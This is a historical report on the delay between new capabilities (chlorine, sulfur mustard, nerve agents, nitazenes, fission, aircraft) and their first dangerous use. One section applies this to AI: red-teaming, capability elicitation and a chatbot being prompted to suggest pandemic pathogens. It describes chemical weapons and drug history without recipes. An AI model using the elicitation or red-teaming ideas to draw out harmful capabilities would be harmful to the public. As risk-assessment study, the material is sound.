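# How long dangerous uses of new capabilities take to be discovered

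## When does the delay start, and when does it end?

New technologies often make a harmful act possible long before anyone commits it. Chemists had known about most of the poison gases used in the First World War for more than sixty years before an army released one. The length of this delay matters to anyone deciding how long to watch a new technology before calling it safe.

A capability is something that a substance, machine, program or model makes possible, whether or not anyone has tried it. A dangerous use is one that harms people on purpose. It counts as military use if a state is behind it, and as misuse if criminals, terrorists or others are. The delay is the time from when the capability appears to when someone uses it dangerously, or to when someone notices that use. Its length depends heavily on which start and end dates one chooses.

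Chlorine is a good example. The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered it in 1774, according to Smart's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Research and Development During the Civil War*, a history for the US Army's chemical command. On 5 April 1862 John W. Doughty, a New York schoolteacher, wrote to the US Secretary of War suggesting that shells of liquid chlorine be fired at the Confederates. He sent Abraham Lincoln a diagram a month later, according to the Abraham Lincoln Presidential Library and Museum's *Abraham Lincoln and the Tools of War*. The Union Army did not adopt the idea. In 1899 delegates to a peace conference at The Hague signed a declaration against gas shells. On 22 April 1915 German soldiers at Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. This was the first successful gas attack of the First World War, according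 to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*.

The delay was 88 years if it ended when someone recorded the idea, 125 if it ended when governments acted on the danger, and 141 if it ended when an army carried out the idea.

### Possible starts

The delay can reasonably start from at least three dates. The first is when somebody understood the principle. The second is when the capability first existed in working form, however small or crude. In this report, that date is the capability's "appearance", and delays run from it unless labeled otherwise. The third is the date of cheap supply, when people outside the laboratory could get the capability in quantity.

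A machine can take decades to go from principle to working form, but for a substance the two nearly coincide, since a chemist who has isolated a gas already has some of it. For chlorine, the hard date to fix is when a cheap supply became available. According to the Chlorine Institute's *History*, an industry association's account, Claude-Louis Berthollet made a bleach from the gas in 1785, so chlorine had a commercial use within eleven years of its isolation. But an army could not use bleach as a gas weapon. In the United States, a plant in Maine was the first to make chlorine for bleach by electrolysis, in 1892, and the first commercial delivery of liquefied chlorine in cylinders came in 1909. The army at Ypres was German, so these American dates are only stand-ins, and the German ones may well be earlier.

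The table gives the delay in years for each pairing of start and end.

| Start | To recognition (1862) | To official recognition (1899) | To first use (1915) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, 1774 | 88 | 125 | 141 |
| Electrolytic chlorine in the US, 1892 | −30 | 7 | 23 |
| Liquefied chlorine in cylinders in the US, 1909 | −47 | −10 | 6 |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would think that the dangerous use of chlorine came soon after the capability. That row's six years is more useful than 141 for estimating how much time a government has to prepare once a dangerous thing becomes easy to buy. But only the top row shows how long people can overlook something that is already in front of them.

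### Possible ends

Recognition is the first dated record that someone saw the dangerous use as possible. This date is always the latest possible one, because an older record may turn up in an archive. It also depends on how the use is described, so a delay means little unless the exact use is stated. Doughty's letter is an early record for chlorine shells, but the idea of gas shells in general goes back at least to the Crimean War. Pitschmann (2014), in *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, mentions a plan from that war to take Sevastopol with sulphur dioxide, and a design for shells filled with an arsenic compound. Smart quotes an Edinburgh professor, George Wilson, who wrote in 1854 of a proposed "suffocating bombshell" and wanted to protect British soldiers with a charcoal mask. The chemist John Stenhouse had designed that mask against industrial gases, including chlorine.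 Counting from the discovery of chlorine in 1774, the delay is 80 years if it ends with Wilson and 88 if it ends with Doughty. If the use is simply "poison as a weapon", recognition came thousands of years before chlorine was discovered.

The delay ends at first use, which is the first documented time someone carried out the dangerous use or attempted it, even if the attempt failed. German gunners fired gas shells in October 1914 and January 1915, and the chemicals were ineffective both times. First use of gas shells in this war therefore came some months before Ypres. A few months make little difference to a span of 141 years, but they would matter a great deal for a technology whose whole delay lasted less than a year.

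The end of the delay also depends on whose use is counted. According to the Small Wars Journal, a non-state organisation first used a chemical weapon in warfare on 19 June 1990, when the Tamil Tigers attacked an army base in Sri Lanka. That was 75 years after Ypres. A single figure for both military use and non-state misuse would hide how different their delays can be.

Official recognition is the date on which a body responsible for defence, safety or law acted on the danger. For chlorine, the obvious candidate is the Hague declaration of 29 July 1899. In the ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the signatories agree not to use projectiles whose only purpose is to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The declaration names no chemical, so it covers chlorine only by description. It bound only the powers that joined, and Britain joined on 30 August 1907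 (British treaty record, FCDO, 1907), which makes the British delay 133 years.

One could also argue for a much earlier date. In April 1863, a year after Doughty's letter, the US War Department issued General Orders No. 100, which excluded "the use of poison in any manner" from modern warfare. Its examples were wells, food and arms, so probably no one in the department was thinking of gas.

Official recognition of a dangerous use can also leave out the specific method or substance. The 1899 declaration covered projectiles, but the gas at Ypres was released from cylinders, so the attack did not break the declaration's express wording, as HistoryNet points out. If the delay ended only when a treaty listed chlorine by name, it would still be running. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, classes chlorine as a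 "non-scheduled chemical" in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, meaning that it is absent from the convention's lists. The convention still covers chlorine because it defines chemical weapons by purpose. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the chemical disarmament blog The Trench, explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm or kill.

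The last end point is common use, and for gas it came almost at once. Armies released toxic chemicals daily from April 1915 to the end of the war, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Pitschmann estimates that the main powers produced more than 200,000 tons and that gas put about a million soldiers out of action, roughly a tenth of whom died. Nearly all of the harm came after common use began, so a delay measured only to first use gives no idea of the scale of that harm.

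### Negative delays

A delay is negative if its end date comes before its start date, which sometimes happens because the start date is set late. Doughty proposed chlorine shells 47 years before American firms sold the liquefied gas in cylinders, so counting from those sales gives a delay of −47 years. But chlorine had already been known for 88 years when he wrote, so the negative number reflects the timing of supply more than his foresight.

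In other cases, people foresee a use of something that does not yet exist in working form. A declaration from the 1899 Hague conference, which Chest of Books reprints in *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*, banned for five years the dropping of explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The first powered aeroplane flew in 1903, so on a generous reading, official recognition of bombing from aeroplanes has a delay of minus four years. But "other new methods" would cover almost anything that flies. Forecasts this vague are easy to find once one knows how things turned out, so a strict count would accept only those that named both the capability and the use.

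The delay for poison gas can be positive or negative, depending on when it starts. The 1899 ban came 125 years after the discovery of chlorine but sixteen years before the first gas attack that worked. In *The World's Red Line*, the political scientist Price (2013) treats the ban as early. He argues that the delegates banned a weapon that armies had yet to develop into a standard tool, and that agreement was relatively easy because nobody had it. On that account, the early date partly reflects how little the signatories gave up, and sixteen years of warning did not prevent the attack at Ypres.

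### Undiscovered and merely unused

The 141 years from Scheele to Ypres are the sum of two quite different waits:

time to first use = time to recognition + time from recognition to first use

141 = 88 + 53

Only the 88 years can be a delay in discovery. During the other 53, the idea was on paper but nobody carried it out. A list of long delays that included both periods would exaggerate how slow people are to see danger. This problem is separate from the biases in how such lists are compiled.

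People leave a known use alone for many reasons. Some ideas are impractical. In 1864 Forrest Shepherd, a professor of agricultural chemistry, proposed drifting a cloud of acid vapour over the trenches at Petersburg, and Smart thinks the quantities required may explain why officials filed his letter away. Other ideas meet indifference. Smart suspects that Doughty's plan went to a chief of ordnance whom one author described as "congenitally immune to new ideas". When the Confederate artillery chief asked about stink-shells, the Confederate ordnance department replied "none on hand; don't keep them; will make if ordered", and apparently no one ordered any.

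The Second World War is the extreme case, because people already knew by then how chemical agents could be used as weapons. Pitschmann estimates that the great powers held more than 400,000 tons of these agents, yet only Japan used them in battle, to a limited extent, in China. Price attributes the broader non-use to fear of retaliation, doubts about usefulness, inadequate stocks, and moral and legal restraint. These constraints were weaker in 1915, when a deadlocked trench war and a large chemical industry encouraged the use of gas.

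The line between undiscovered and unused is less clear than the sum suggests. Doughty was a schoolteacher with no standing in military affairs. Smart writes that the concepts of the Civil War "were not forgotten", but traces no path from Doughty's letter to the German programme, and the Germans may well have had the idea independently. If so, one man in New York knew of the use, but for practical purposes it was undiscovered by everyone in a position to act on it. Dating discovery from the first record therefore gives the shortest defensible figure for the delay in discovery. The delay until people who could act on the idea knew of it could be much longer, but its end can seldom be dated.

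People also sometimes believe they have found a use that does not exist. In 1862 a Southern planter proposed spreading yellow fever in occupied New Orleans with infected bodies and clothing, and two years later a Kentucky doctor tried something similar from Bermuda. Mosquitoes carry yellow fever and clothing does not, so neither plan could have worked. A record of an idea is evidence of what someone believed, but finding out whether the capability is real takes a test.

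### From an idea to observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) is meant to help researchers judge how likely people are to use an AI system for a particular malicious purpose. It separates the idea, the test and actual use into three stages.

- **Plausibility:** can X do Y at all, even once? The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to make the system do the harmful thing. Proof is unnecessary. If a model can invent harmless new chemicals, it is plausible that it could invent harmful ones.
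- **Performance:** how well does X do Y? This covers reliability, cost, ease of use and, above all, the advantage over tools that an attacker already has.
- **Observed use:** do people use X for Y in practice? Here the framework looks at the form that the misuse takes, who is behind it and how often it happens.

A 2023 exercise shows why the first two need separating. Students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the result gained traction among policymakers. The exercise bore on plausibility, but it did not compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbot added. Goldstein and Sastry report that later studies that made such comparisons found more mixed results.

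The stages correspond only loosely to the end points of a delay. Recognition comes before all three, in a preliminary step that Goldstein and Sastry call Stage 0, when somebody first thinks of Y. Doughty's letter belongs to Stage 0. Plausibility requires some testing as well as recognition, and nobody seems to have tested his shell. Performance has no matching end point, but it accounts for a good part of the wait between recognition and first use. The German gas shells of 1914, for example, were plausible weapons that performed badly. Observed use includes both first use and common use, which differ in frequency. Official recognition is not a stage. It can come after any of the stages, and in 1899 it came before anyone had shown that gas worked on a battlefield.

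The framework's designers acknowledge that it can fail at Stage 0, because it reduces uncertainty only about uses that someone has thought to ask about. In their example, people might not think to ask whether an AI system with a synthetic voice and access to a radio could break into air traffic control channels and cause crashes. People can also ask about the wrong use. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public source code for encryption would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. An early warning about one use of a technology therefore should not count as recognition of another.

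The start of the delay is uncertain for AI as well. Developers train a model rather than design it by hand, so they may not know what it can do or how much skill it takes to draw an ability out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. Elicitation means drawing out an ability through a better prompt, added tools, more computing time or light further training. One study they cite found that putting "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance. An ability that a model has but nobody has found yet is a latent capability. If it was there when training ended, it counts as having appeared then, even though no one could have recorded it at the time.

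Testing before release can shorten the delay, but it cannot guarantee that testers will learn everything a model can do. When they conclude that a model cannot do a task, they cannot be certain whether it lacks the ability or they failed to elicit it. A company that tests on a small scale may release a model it believes is safe and leave the public to discover what its testers missed.

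## How long did known chemicals wait before they were used as weapons or street drugs?

Scheele discovered chlorine 141 years before the attack at Ypres. During the last hundred of those years, inventors repeatedly proposed poison gas weapons to governments, which rejected them for a different reason each time.

### Chlorine

In 1811 and 1812 Thomas Cochrane, a British naval officer, proposed sending ships of burning sulphur against French ports to choke the defenders. The Prince Regent passed the plan to a panel that included two admirals and the Duke of York. According to HistoryNet, the panel saw merit in it but feared that an enemy would learn the method and use it against Britain. A commission rejected the plan again in 1846, this time as contrary to the principles of civilised warfare, according to a history published by Plaza y Valdés.

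Cochrane tried once more in 1854, when he was nearly 80 and Britain was at war with Russia, this time proposing an attack on the naval fortress at Kronstadt. A secret Admiralty committee sent questions to the physicist and chemist Michael Faraday. In *Faraday to Thomas Byam Martin 7 August 1854*, Faraday accepted that the proposal was "correct in theory" (plausibility, in Goldstein and Sastry's terms) but could not judge whether it would work on the scale required (performance), because there were almost no relevant facts. He added that an enemy who expected the attack could give his men respirators. Two days later the committee recommended against the plan without seeking a trial, which might have settled the question, and the First Lord of the Admiralty agreed.

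The idea came up again within a year. According to Hansard, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told the House of Commons in May 1855 that he had referred Dundonald's invention to several scientists, including Faraday, Lyon Playfair and Thomas Graham. Playfair had his own proposal, the arsenic shell of the Crimean War, which Stephenson, in *Stink Vessels*, counts among the better documented modern proposals. Playfair could not understand why armies thought it legitimate to fill shells with molten metal but not with a poisonous vapour. The government approved none of these ideas.

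Cochrane wanted to burn sulphur rather than use chlorine, but his method, a cloud drifting on the wind, is closer to the 1915 attack at Ypres than Doughty's chlorine shell was. If recognition means thinking of that method, it came by 1812, only 38 years after Scheele isolated chlorine. Something other than a failure to think of it must then explain the remaining 103 years of delay.

The American Civil War produced more proposals, but they drew on a narrow range of substances, mostly ones that the proposers knew from industry or medicine. Joseph Lott of Hartford, Connecticut, wanted to use fire engines to spray Confederate trenches with chloroform, a common anaesthetic. A Union commodore heard that the crew of a Confederate ironclad meant to use chloroform on the men inside the *Monitor*. Isham Walker, a Confederate private, proposed attacking a Union fort with poison gas from a balloon. Smart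 lists seven agents of the First World War that chemists had discovered before 1861, from chlorine in 1774 to chloropicrin in 1848. Phosgene and sulfur mustard, which did great damage half a century later, do not appear among the proposals that Smart describes. The proposers seem to have considered only substances they already knew, and most of the chemists who knew about others were not looking for weapons.

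Confederate engineers at Petersburg may have come closest to using gas. They gave sentries in the tunnels cartridges of suffocating smoke in case Union miners broke through, but Smart found no report that anyone lit one.

By 1914 armies had begun to search for chemical weapons themselves. The British War Office started trials of tear gas in shells in 1913–14, and in November 1914 the Royal Society set up a committee to develop chemical weapons, according to Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas*. Two German attempts failed before Ypres. British and Indian troops did not notice the irritant in the shells fired at them in October, and the liquid in the shells fired at the Russians in January failed to vaporise in the cold. France sent riot-control cartridges to the front in February, also without much success, according to Simon Jones Historian, a military historian's website. The chemist Jocelyn Thorpe,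 who had found a tear gas for the British in London, claimed that the War Office believed in it only after somebody paid a small boy a shilling to stand in a trench during a test.

Fritz Haber, who directed a leading research institute in Berlin, then urged the German army to release chlorine from cylinders, and he supervised the preparations at Ypres. Commanders had chlorine in bulk, and the deadlock at the front gave them a reason to try something new. A complement is a second invention, supply or circumstance without which a dangerous use is not practical. The chlorine supply and the deadlock were both complements, and neither added to what people knew about chlorine.

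Haber's importance is harder to judge. Unlike Doughty, he had access to generals, and an idea without a sponsor like him could go unused for decades. But given the British and French efforts, some army would probably have used poison gas in that war without him, though perhaps a different gas and perhaps a year or two later.

### Sulfur mustard

The exact date when sulfur mustard, or mustard gas, was first synthesized is unclear, according to Amini, Solaymani-dodaran and colleagues (2024) in *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent*. They credit César Despretz with making it in 1822, followed by Albert Niemann and Frederick Guthrie in 1860. According to Razavi, Salamati and colleagues (2012) in *A review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard in Iranian veterans*, Guthrie noted in 1860 that it raised blisters, and Victor Meyer made it in pure form in 1886.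 The German army first used it in 1917, which was 95 years after Despretz's work, 57 after Guthrie's and 31 after Meyer's.

Recognition, as used here, requires someone to see the injury a substance causes as useful. Guthrie knew in 1860 that mustard injured people, but only as a laboratory hazard, and chemists usually respond to a hazard by taking more care. His observation therefore does not count as recognition, which may not have happened for mustard until the First World War.

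Mustard's ability to burn skin probably became useful to armies because of the gas mask. By 1917 soldiers on both sides had masks that protected them reasonably well against chlorine. Mustard burns the skin and eyes as well as the lungs, and Razavi and colleagues note that the troops had nothing to cover their skin. Two chemists, Lommel and Steinkopf, worked out how to produce it on a large scale for the German army.

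Razavi and colleagues report that sulfur mustard caused 124,752 of the British army's 160,970 gas injuries (77.5 per cent) and 75 per cent of the American army's. Honeyman, Heslop and colleagues (2025), in *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, reviewed 121 recorded incidents of chemical weapon use up to October 2023 and found sulfur mustard more often than any other identified agent.

German troops first used phosgene, discovered in 1812, later in 1915, and French forces introduced hydrogen cyanide, discovered in 1782, in 1916. Along with chlorine and mustard, that makes four substances with delays of 95 to 141 years, all of which ended within 27 months of each other during the First World War. The delays differ almost entirely because chemists discovered the substances at different times. If an equally desperate war between equally industrial states had begun thirty years earlier, each delay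 would probably have been about thirty years shorter. Because the same war ended all four delays, they are statistically closer to one observation than to four.

### Tabun and the other nerve agents

The organophosphates allow a better comparison, because the danger of this one family of chemicals went unnoticed for decades, and then the chemicals reached an army within months. The family includes many insecticides and the nerve agents, which are poisons that disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles.

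Wladimir Moschnin and Philippe de Clermont made tetraethyl pyrophosphate, one of the first organophosphates, in Paris in 1854. Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues (2025), in *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use*, write that German scientists discovered its toxicity only around 1940. Thakur, Medintz and Walper (2019), in *Enzymatic Bioremediation of Organophosphate Compounds*, give an earlier date, crediting Willy Lange and his student Gerda von Krueger with describing the effects of organophosphates on the nervous system in 1932.

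Both dates can be right, because Lange and von Krueger reported the toxicity of newer members of the family. Chemists took 78 years to learn that the family contained strong poisons, and about 86 to learn that the 1854 compound was one of them.

Chemists could easily have discovered the danger of nerve agents sooner. In 1898 a doctoral student named Schall made a close relative of tabun, the first of the German nerve agents, but misidentified it. His supervisor, August Michaelis, corrected the error in 1903 in a 130-page article. Neither man seems to have noticed any harm. Boczkowski and colleagues suggest that Schall may have made very little of the compound, or that it was less toxic than tabun. Michaelis studied the compound closely, but he was interested in what it was made of, and nothing in his work required him to ask what it would do to a person.

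Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German firm IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides, so he made compounds in the hope that they were poisonous. *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors* (Meyer and Thippeswamy, 2025) dates his discovery of the compound later named tabun to 23 December 1936. A spilled drop gave him a headache, constricted his pupils and made it hard for him to breathe.

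A Reich ordinance of 1935 required IG Farben to report its discovery of tabun to the War Office. According to the writer Lockwood, the rule covered all inventions with military potential, and the army especially wanted to improve on the gases of the First World War. Histories of tabun usually date the report to May 1937, which would mean official recognition came about five months after the discovery.

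It took 78 years for someone to describe the family's toxicity, and five months for tabun to reach the army. The ordinance may explain tabun's shorter delay. Lange and von Krueger's work allows a rough comparison, because they published their findings in 1932, three years before the ordinance, and no army seems to have acted on them straight away. In 1941, nine years after that publication, a British team under Bernard Saunders, inspired by Lange's work, described a related agent.

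The gap between nine years and five months is weaker evidence for compulsory reporting than it looks, because the two cases differ in other ways. Tabun was more toxic, and Germany was rearming. Schrader also understood tabun's strategic importance, so he might have told the army anyway. Still, the ordinance settled whether he should report it and to whom, and Doughty had no such rule. The short delay protected no one, because the ordinance served a government that wanted new weapons, and once officials recognized the danger, the state began preparing to use tabun as a weapon.

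First use took much longer. Germany produced tabun in quantity from 1942 but never fired it. One reason, according to the University of Birmingham's *Nerve gas*, is that the Germans knew the underlying principles were public and assumed the Allies had similar weapons. They overestimated the Allies, but the assumption was reasonable. Besides Saunders's work in Britain, the Soviet chemist Kabachnik independently made sarin, a second German nerve agent, in 1944.

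No army used nerve agents in war until the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–1988, 44 to 52 years after Schrader's accident, when Iraq attacked Iranian soldiers and civilians with tabun and sarin. The first large attacks by a non-state group came when members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Matsumoto attack came 56 years after sarin was discovered in Germany in 1938. The danger of nerve agents was recognized within months, but decades passed before their first use because states that understood these weapons chose, for various reasons, not to use them.

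Pesticide research also led to the next group of nerve agents. Chemists at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, made an insecticide called amiton in 1952. ICI began selling it in 1954 but withdrew it fairly soon, once its toxicity to people became apparent. Compound Interest's *Chemical Warfare* (2015) reports that the British military heard about the toxicity before amiton went on sale and asked for more information. The military's tests eventually led to VX, the best known of the V agents. On this account, the military took notice at most two years after amiton was first made.

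Other accounts describe the events differently. The University of Birmingham mentions the withdrawal before the military's involvement. American Scientist's *Nerve Agents* says ICI made VX itself in 1952, found it too toxic for farming and passed it to Porton Down, the government's chemical weapons research centre. The accounts differ by only a few years, and in all three the delay is very short compared with chlorine's.

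Porton Down had good reason to be quick, because its scientists already held captured German research on nerve agents and were looking for more. According to Discover's *VX Nerve Agent*, the historian Schmidt thinks the British government also expected expertise in V agents to help it bargain with the United States for nuclear weapons technology. Amiton's high toxicity to humans made it a commercial failure for its makers but a success for Porton Down. The same reversal recurs in the case of drug-design software used to design toxic molecules.

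The government code-named amiton VG and made it at Nancekuke, a chemical defence site in Cornwall. Four decades later, the Countess of Mar was still asking ministers how the Nancekuke product differed from the one ICI had sold to farmers (Hansard, 1994). Misuse of the V agents came in the 1990s, when Aum Shinrikyo experimented with VX. In 2017, assassins used VX to kill Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader.

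### Nitazenes

The nitazenes, a class of synthetic opioids, also came out of commercial research. Chemists at the Swiss company CIBA developed them as painkillers in the 1950s and published the work in 1957. One of them, etonitazene, reached testing in rats and rhesus monkeys. The drugs relieved pain very well, but they also suppressed breathing and were likely to be addictive. No regulator has approved one for medical use.

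Etonitazene and a second nitazene, clonitazene, came under international control in 1961, only four years after publication and before there was any street trade. Pereira, Quintas and Neng (2025), in *Nitazenes*, mention only two episodes of use before 2019. Recreational use in Moscow killed ten people in 1998, 37 years after the drugs were controlled, and one person in Utah made the drug for personal use in 2003.

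The street market for nitazenes began in 2019. Analysts detected one of them, isotonitazene, in Canada in March and in Estonia in April of that year, according to Barra, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene*. Tennessee counted 10 deaths involving nitazenes in 2020 and 42 in 2021. In 2023, nitazenes were present in 29 per cent of opioid-related deaths in Estonia and 48 per cent in Latvia, and in 2024 they were involved in 179 deaths in the United Kingdom.

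Most of the evidence suggests that dealers rediscovered the nitazenes rather than discovering them independently, which affects how to interpret the 62 years between CIBA's publication and the drugs' appearance on the street market. The recipe had been in university libraries since the 1950s, and pharmacologists kept using etonitazene as a research tool. Pergolizzi, Raffa and colleagues (2023), in *Old Drugs and New Challenges*, think that chemists in clandestine laboratories went back through the old research literature after regulators got better at banning variants of fentanyl, the opioid that dominated the illegal market. Pereira and colleagues also connect the trend to the class-wide bans on fentanyl-type drugs in the late 2010s.

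That explanation fits the timing, but it is an inference, because clandestine chemists don't publish what they read. The Moscow and Utah cases also fit, since they show that people could find and make these drugs at least 21 years before a market formed. Dealers probably had no reason to switch while heroin and fentanyl were available. If so, the ban was an unintended complement that gave them a reason, much as the gas mask created a use for mustard gas.

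Chemists who make new nitazenes did not have to find out that this class of strong opioids is dangerous, because someone at CIBA already had. Finding a new variant could still be called discovery, since the substance itself is new. Many of the nitazenes now on sale are not among the two that governments controlled in 1961, and new ones keep appearing. The compound that Barra and colleagues identified had never before been found in street drugs.

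The 1961 warning helped less than it might have because it named only two substances. Isotonitazene was on the market for about two years before it came under international control in 2021, and new variants then replaced it. Health officials were also slow. Pergolizzi and colleagues report that a search for "nitazene" on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention returned nothing on 9 June 2022, three years after the first detections. Routine drug tests miss most nitazenes, so the trade may have begun before those first detections in 2019.

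Selling nitazenes also fits the definition of dangerous use less clearly than an army's use of a chemical weapon does, because dealers do not intend to harm their customers. But many buyers do not know that the pill or powder contains a nitazene, and sellers who conceal such a strong drug expose them to a risk they did not choose.

### Nuclear fission

At the opposite extreme, governments were exploring military uses of nuclear fission within about four months of its discovery. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence for fission in December 1938. By April 1939 the German Reich Ministry of Education had banned uranium exports and was holding a secret meeting on military applications, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. That month the Japanese government began a study of fission weapons, and several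 British physicists urged their government to secure uranium ore from the Belgian Congo.

Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 1939, that the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner had drafted. A few weeks later Igor Kurchatov told the Soviet government that a bomb might be possible. Within about nine months, scientists or officials in five countries had raised that possibility.

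This case moved faster than chlorine for three reasons. Physicists could estimate the energy of fission on paper as soon as they accepted the result, so they did not need a battlefield trial to see that it was enormous. Some were ready for the discovery, such as Szilard, who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933 and lacked only a nucleus that would sustain one. The discovery also came as Europe prepared for war, when governments were unusually willing to listen to physicists. If it had come in 1928, governments might have taken longer to listen.

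In the spring of 1939, Szilard also asked fellow physicists to stop publishing on fission. They refused because publishing was how they established credit for a discovery. He then suggested that authors submit papers as usual, so that journals could record who had been first, and that editors hold back the sensitive ones until it was safe to print them. The scheme was hard to run, but some journals adopted it.

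Szilard's scheme seems to have unintentionally strengthened Soviet physicists' suspicion that a weapon was possible. Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the American journal *Physical Review*. They took the silence as confirmation and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility of a weapon seriously. The basic result was already public, and everyone in the field was reading the literature, so a sudden gap was informative. The scheme may still have denied other countries useful details, but it could not hide the danger from people who already suspected it.

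The United States dropped the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, six years and eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission. Most of that time went into producing the fissile material needed to turn the idea into a weapon. The length of the delay again depends heavily on the starting point. It was three weeks if measured from the first working bomb, which the Americans tested in July 1945. Scientists had recognized that a bomb might be possible six years before one existed.

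### Dates and delays

Each delay in the table runs from appearance and is in years unless another unit is given. For fission, appearance means the discovery of the effect, and for the nitazenes it means publication. The Hague declaration of 1899 covered mustard and chlorine by description, without naming them. The organophosphate delay runs from the compound of 1854 to the first military use of any organophosphate.

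| Case | Appearance | Recognition | Official recognition | First use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1774 | 1862 (88) | 1899 (125) | 1915 (141) |
| Sulfur mustard | 1822 or 1860 | Uncertain, by 1917 | 1899 (77 or 39) | 1917 (95 or 57) |
| Organophosphates as a family | 1854 | By 1937 (83) | 1937 (83) | 1980–88 (126–134) |
| Tabun | December 1936 | By May 1937 (5 months) | May 1937 (5 months) | 1980–88 (44–52) |
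| V agents, from amiton | 1952 | By 1954 (2 or less) | By 1954 (2 or less) | 1990s (about 40) |
| Nitazenes | 1957 | By 1961 (4 or less) | 1961 (4) | 1998 (41); street market 2019 (62) |
| Nuclear fission | December 1938 | By April 1939 (4 months) | April 1939 (4 months) | August 1945 (6 years 8 months) |

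## How long did it take for aircraft to be used in war, hijacked and flown into buildings?

The Wright brothers first flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. An Italian pilot bombed an enemy camp from an aeroplane just under eight years later. The first recorded hijacking came 27 years after the Wrights' flight, and hijackers flew airliners into buildings nearly 98 years after it. Governments acted on the danger of bombing from the air before aeroplanes existed, but they didn't act on the danger of suicide hijacking until it had killed nearly 3,000 people.

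### The ban on bombing from the air

Armies had tried to bomb from balloons long before 1903. In 1849 Austrian troops sent small balloons carrying bombs towards Venice, but the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. *Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928), a study of attempts to regulate air war, found no successful bombing from a balloon before 1899, when delegates at The Hague banned the practice along with gas shells.

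A sub-committee voted to make the ban on bombing from balloons permanent, but Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded the full committee to limit it to five years. Holls, in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, attributes the ban to humanitarian reasons alone. Nobody could aim from a balloon, so the bombs might hit people who had nothing to do with the war, without helping the side that dropped them. The time limit left governments free to change their minds if inventors made bombing more accurate. Royse sees no humanitarian sentiment in the ban and thinks the powers gave up bombing only for as long as they expected it to be useless.

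These two accounts overlap, because a bomb that nobody can aim is both useless to an army and dangerous to bystanders. The delegates in 1899 could therefore be humane without giving up a useful weapon. Crozier even argued that a more accurate aircraft would be more humane, because it would confine the destruction to important places.

The German military delegate wanted the words "other new methods" to cover only methods "not yet invented" that resembled balloons. At least one delegate was therefore thinking of future machines, which adds slightly to the evidence from the wording that officials recognized the danger before the aeroplane was invented.

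The ban ran out on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's entry for the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, though Royse gives 1904. The next conference did not meet until 1907. By then airships had engines and could steer, and the French had tested bombing from them. In an introductory note reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, the legal scholars Schindler and Toman attribute the great powers' "more reserved attitude" to this progress.

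France, then the leading air power, consistently opposed renewing the ban. Germany said it would agree only if the other great powers did. Britain wanted renewal, and it had the most to lose from a weapon that could pass over its navy. Most of the small states, which could not afford air fleets, also voted for it. Royse concludes that each country's position depended on its strength in the air. The United States fits this less well, since it voted for the ban even though the aeroplane was invented there, but its army had declined to buy one for the previous two years.

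The new declaration was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join. The ban would also lapse between members in any war that a non-member entered, as it would have under the original *Declaration (IV,1)*. Governments had officially recognised the danger very early, but this achieved almost nothing because the strongest air powers would accept a ban only while the weapon had no military value.

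### The Wrights' offers and the first bombs

The Wrights saw early on that their machine could be used for military reconnaissance. According to the biography *The Wright Brothers*, a British officer, Lieutenant Colonel John Capper, visited them in Ohio in October 1904 and asked them to make his government a proposal. On 10 January 1905 they wrote to ask him whether Britain was really interested, and suggested that an early buyer might gain a lead of several years. Eight days later they wrote to their congressman, offering the US government a machine for "scouting and carrying messages in time of war". In that letter, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Airplane Offer* (2002), they mentioned 105 flights during 1904.

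The US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that the machine had apparently not reached "the stage of practical operation". Wright (1905), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, called this a "flat turndown". When the brothers tried again that October, the board replied in much the same words, then declined to say what a flying machine would have to do. By 1906 its president was Crozier, now a general, who had worked at The Hague to keep the option of aerial bombing open.

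The board received many proposals for flying machines that did not fly, and the Wrights would not demonstrate theirs without an agreement to buy, so the board was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. The British also insisted on seeing a flight first, and they turned the offer down in December 1906. The brothers suspected that Britain only wanted to stay informed and had no wish to hurry an invention that would reduce the protection it got from being an island. The US Army did not announce a competition for an aeroplane until 1908, and the Wrights won it.

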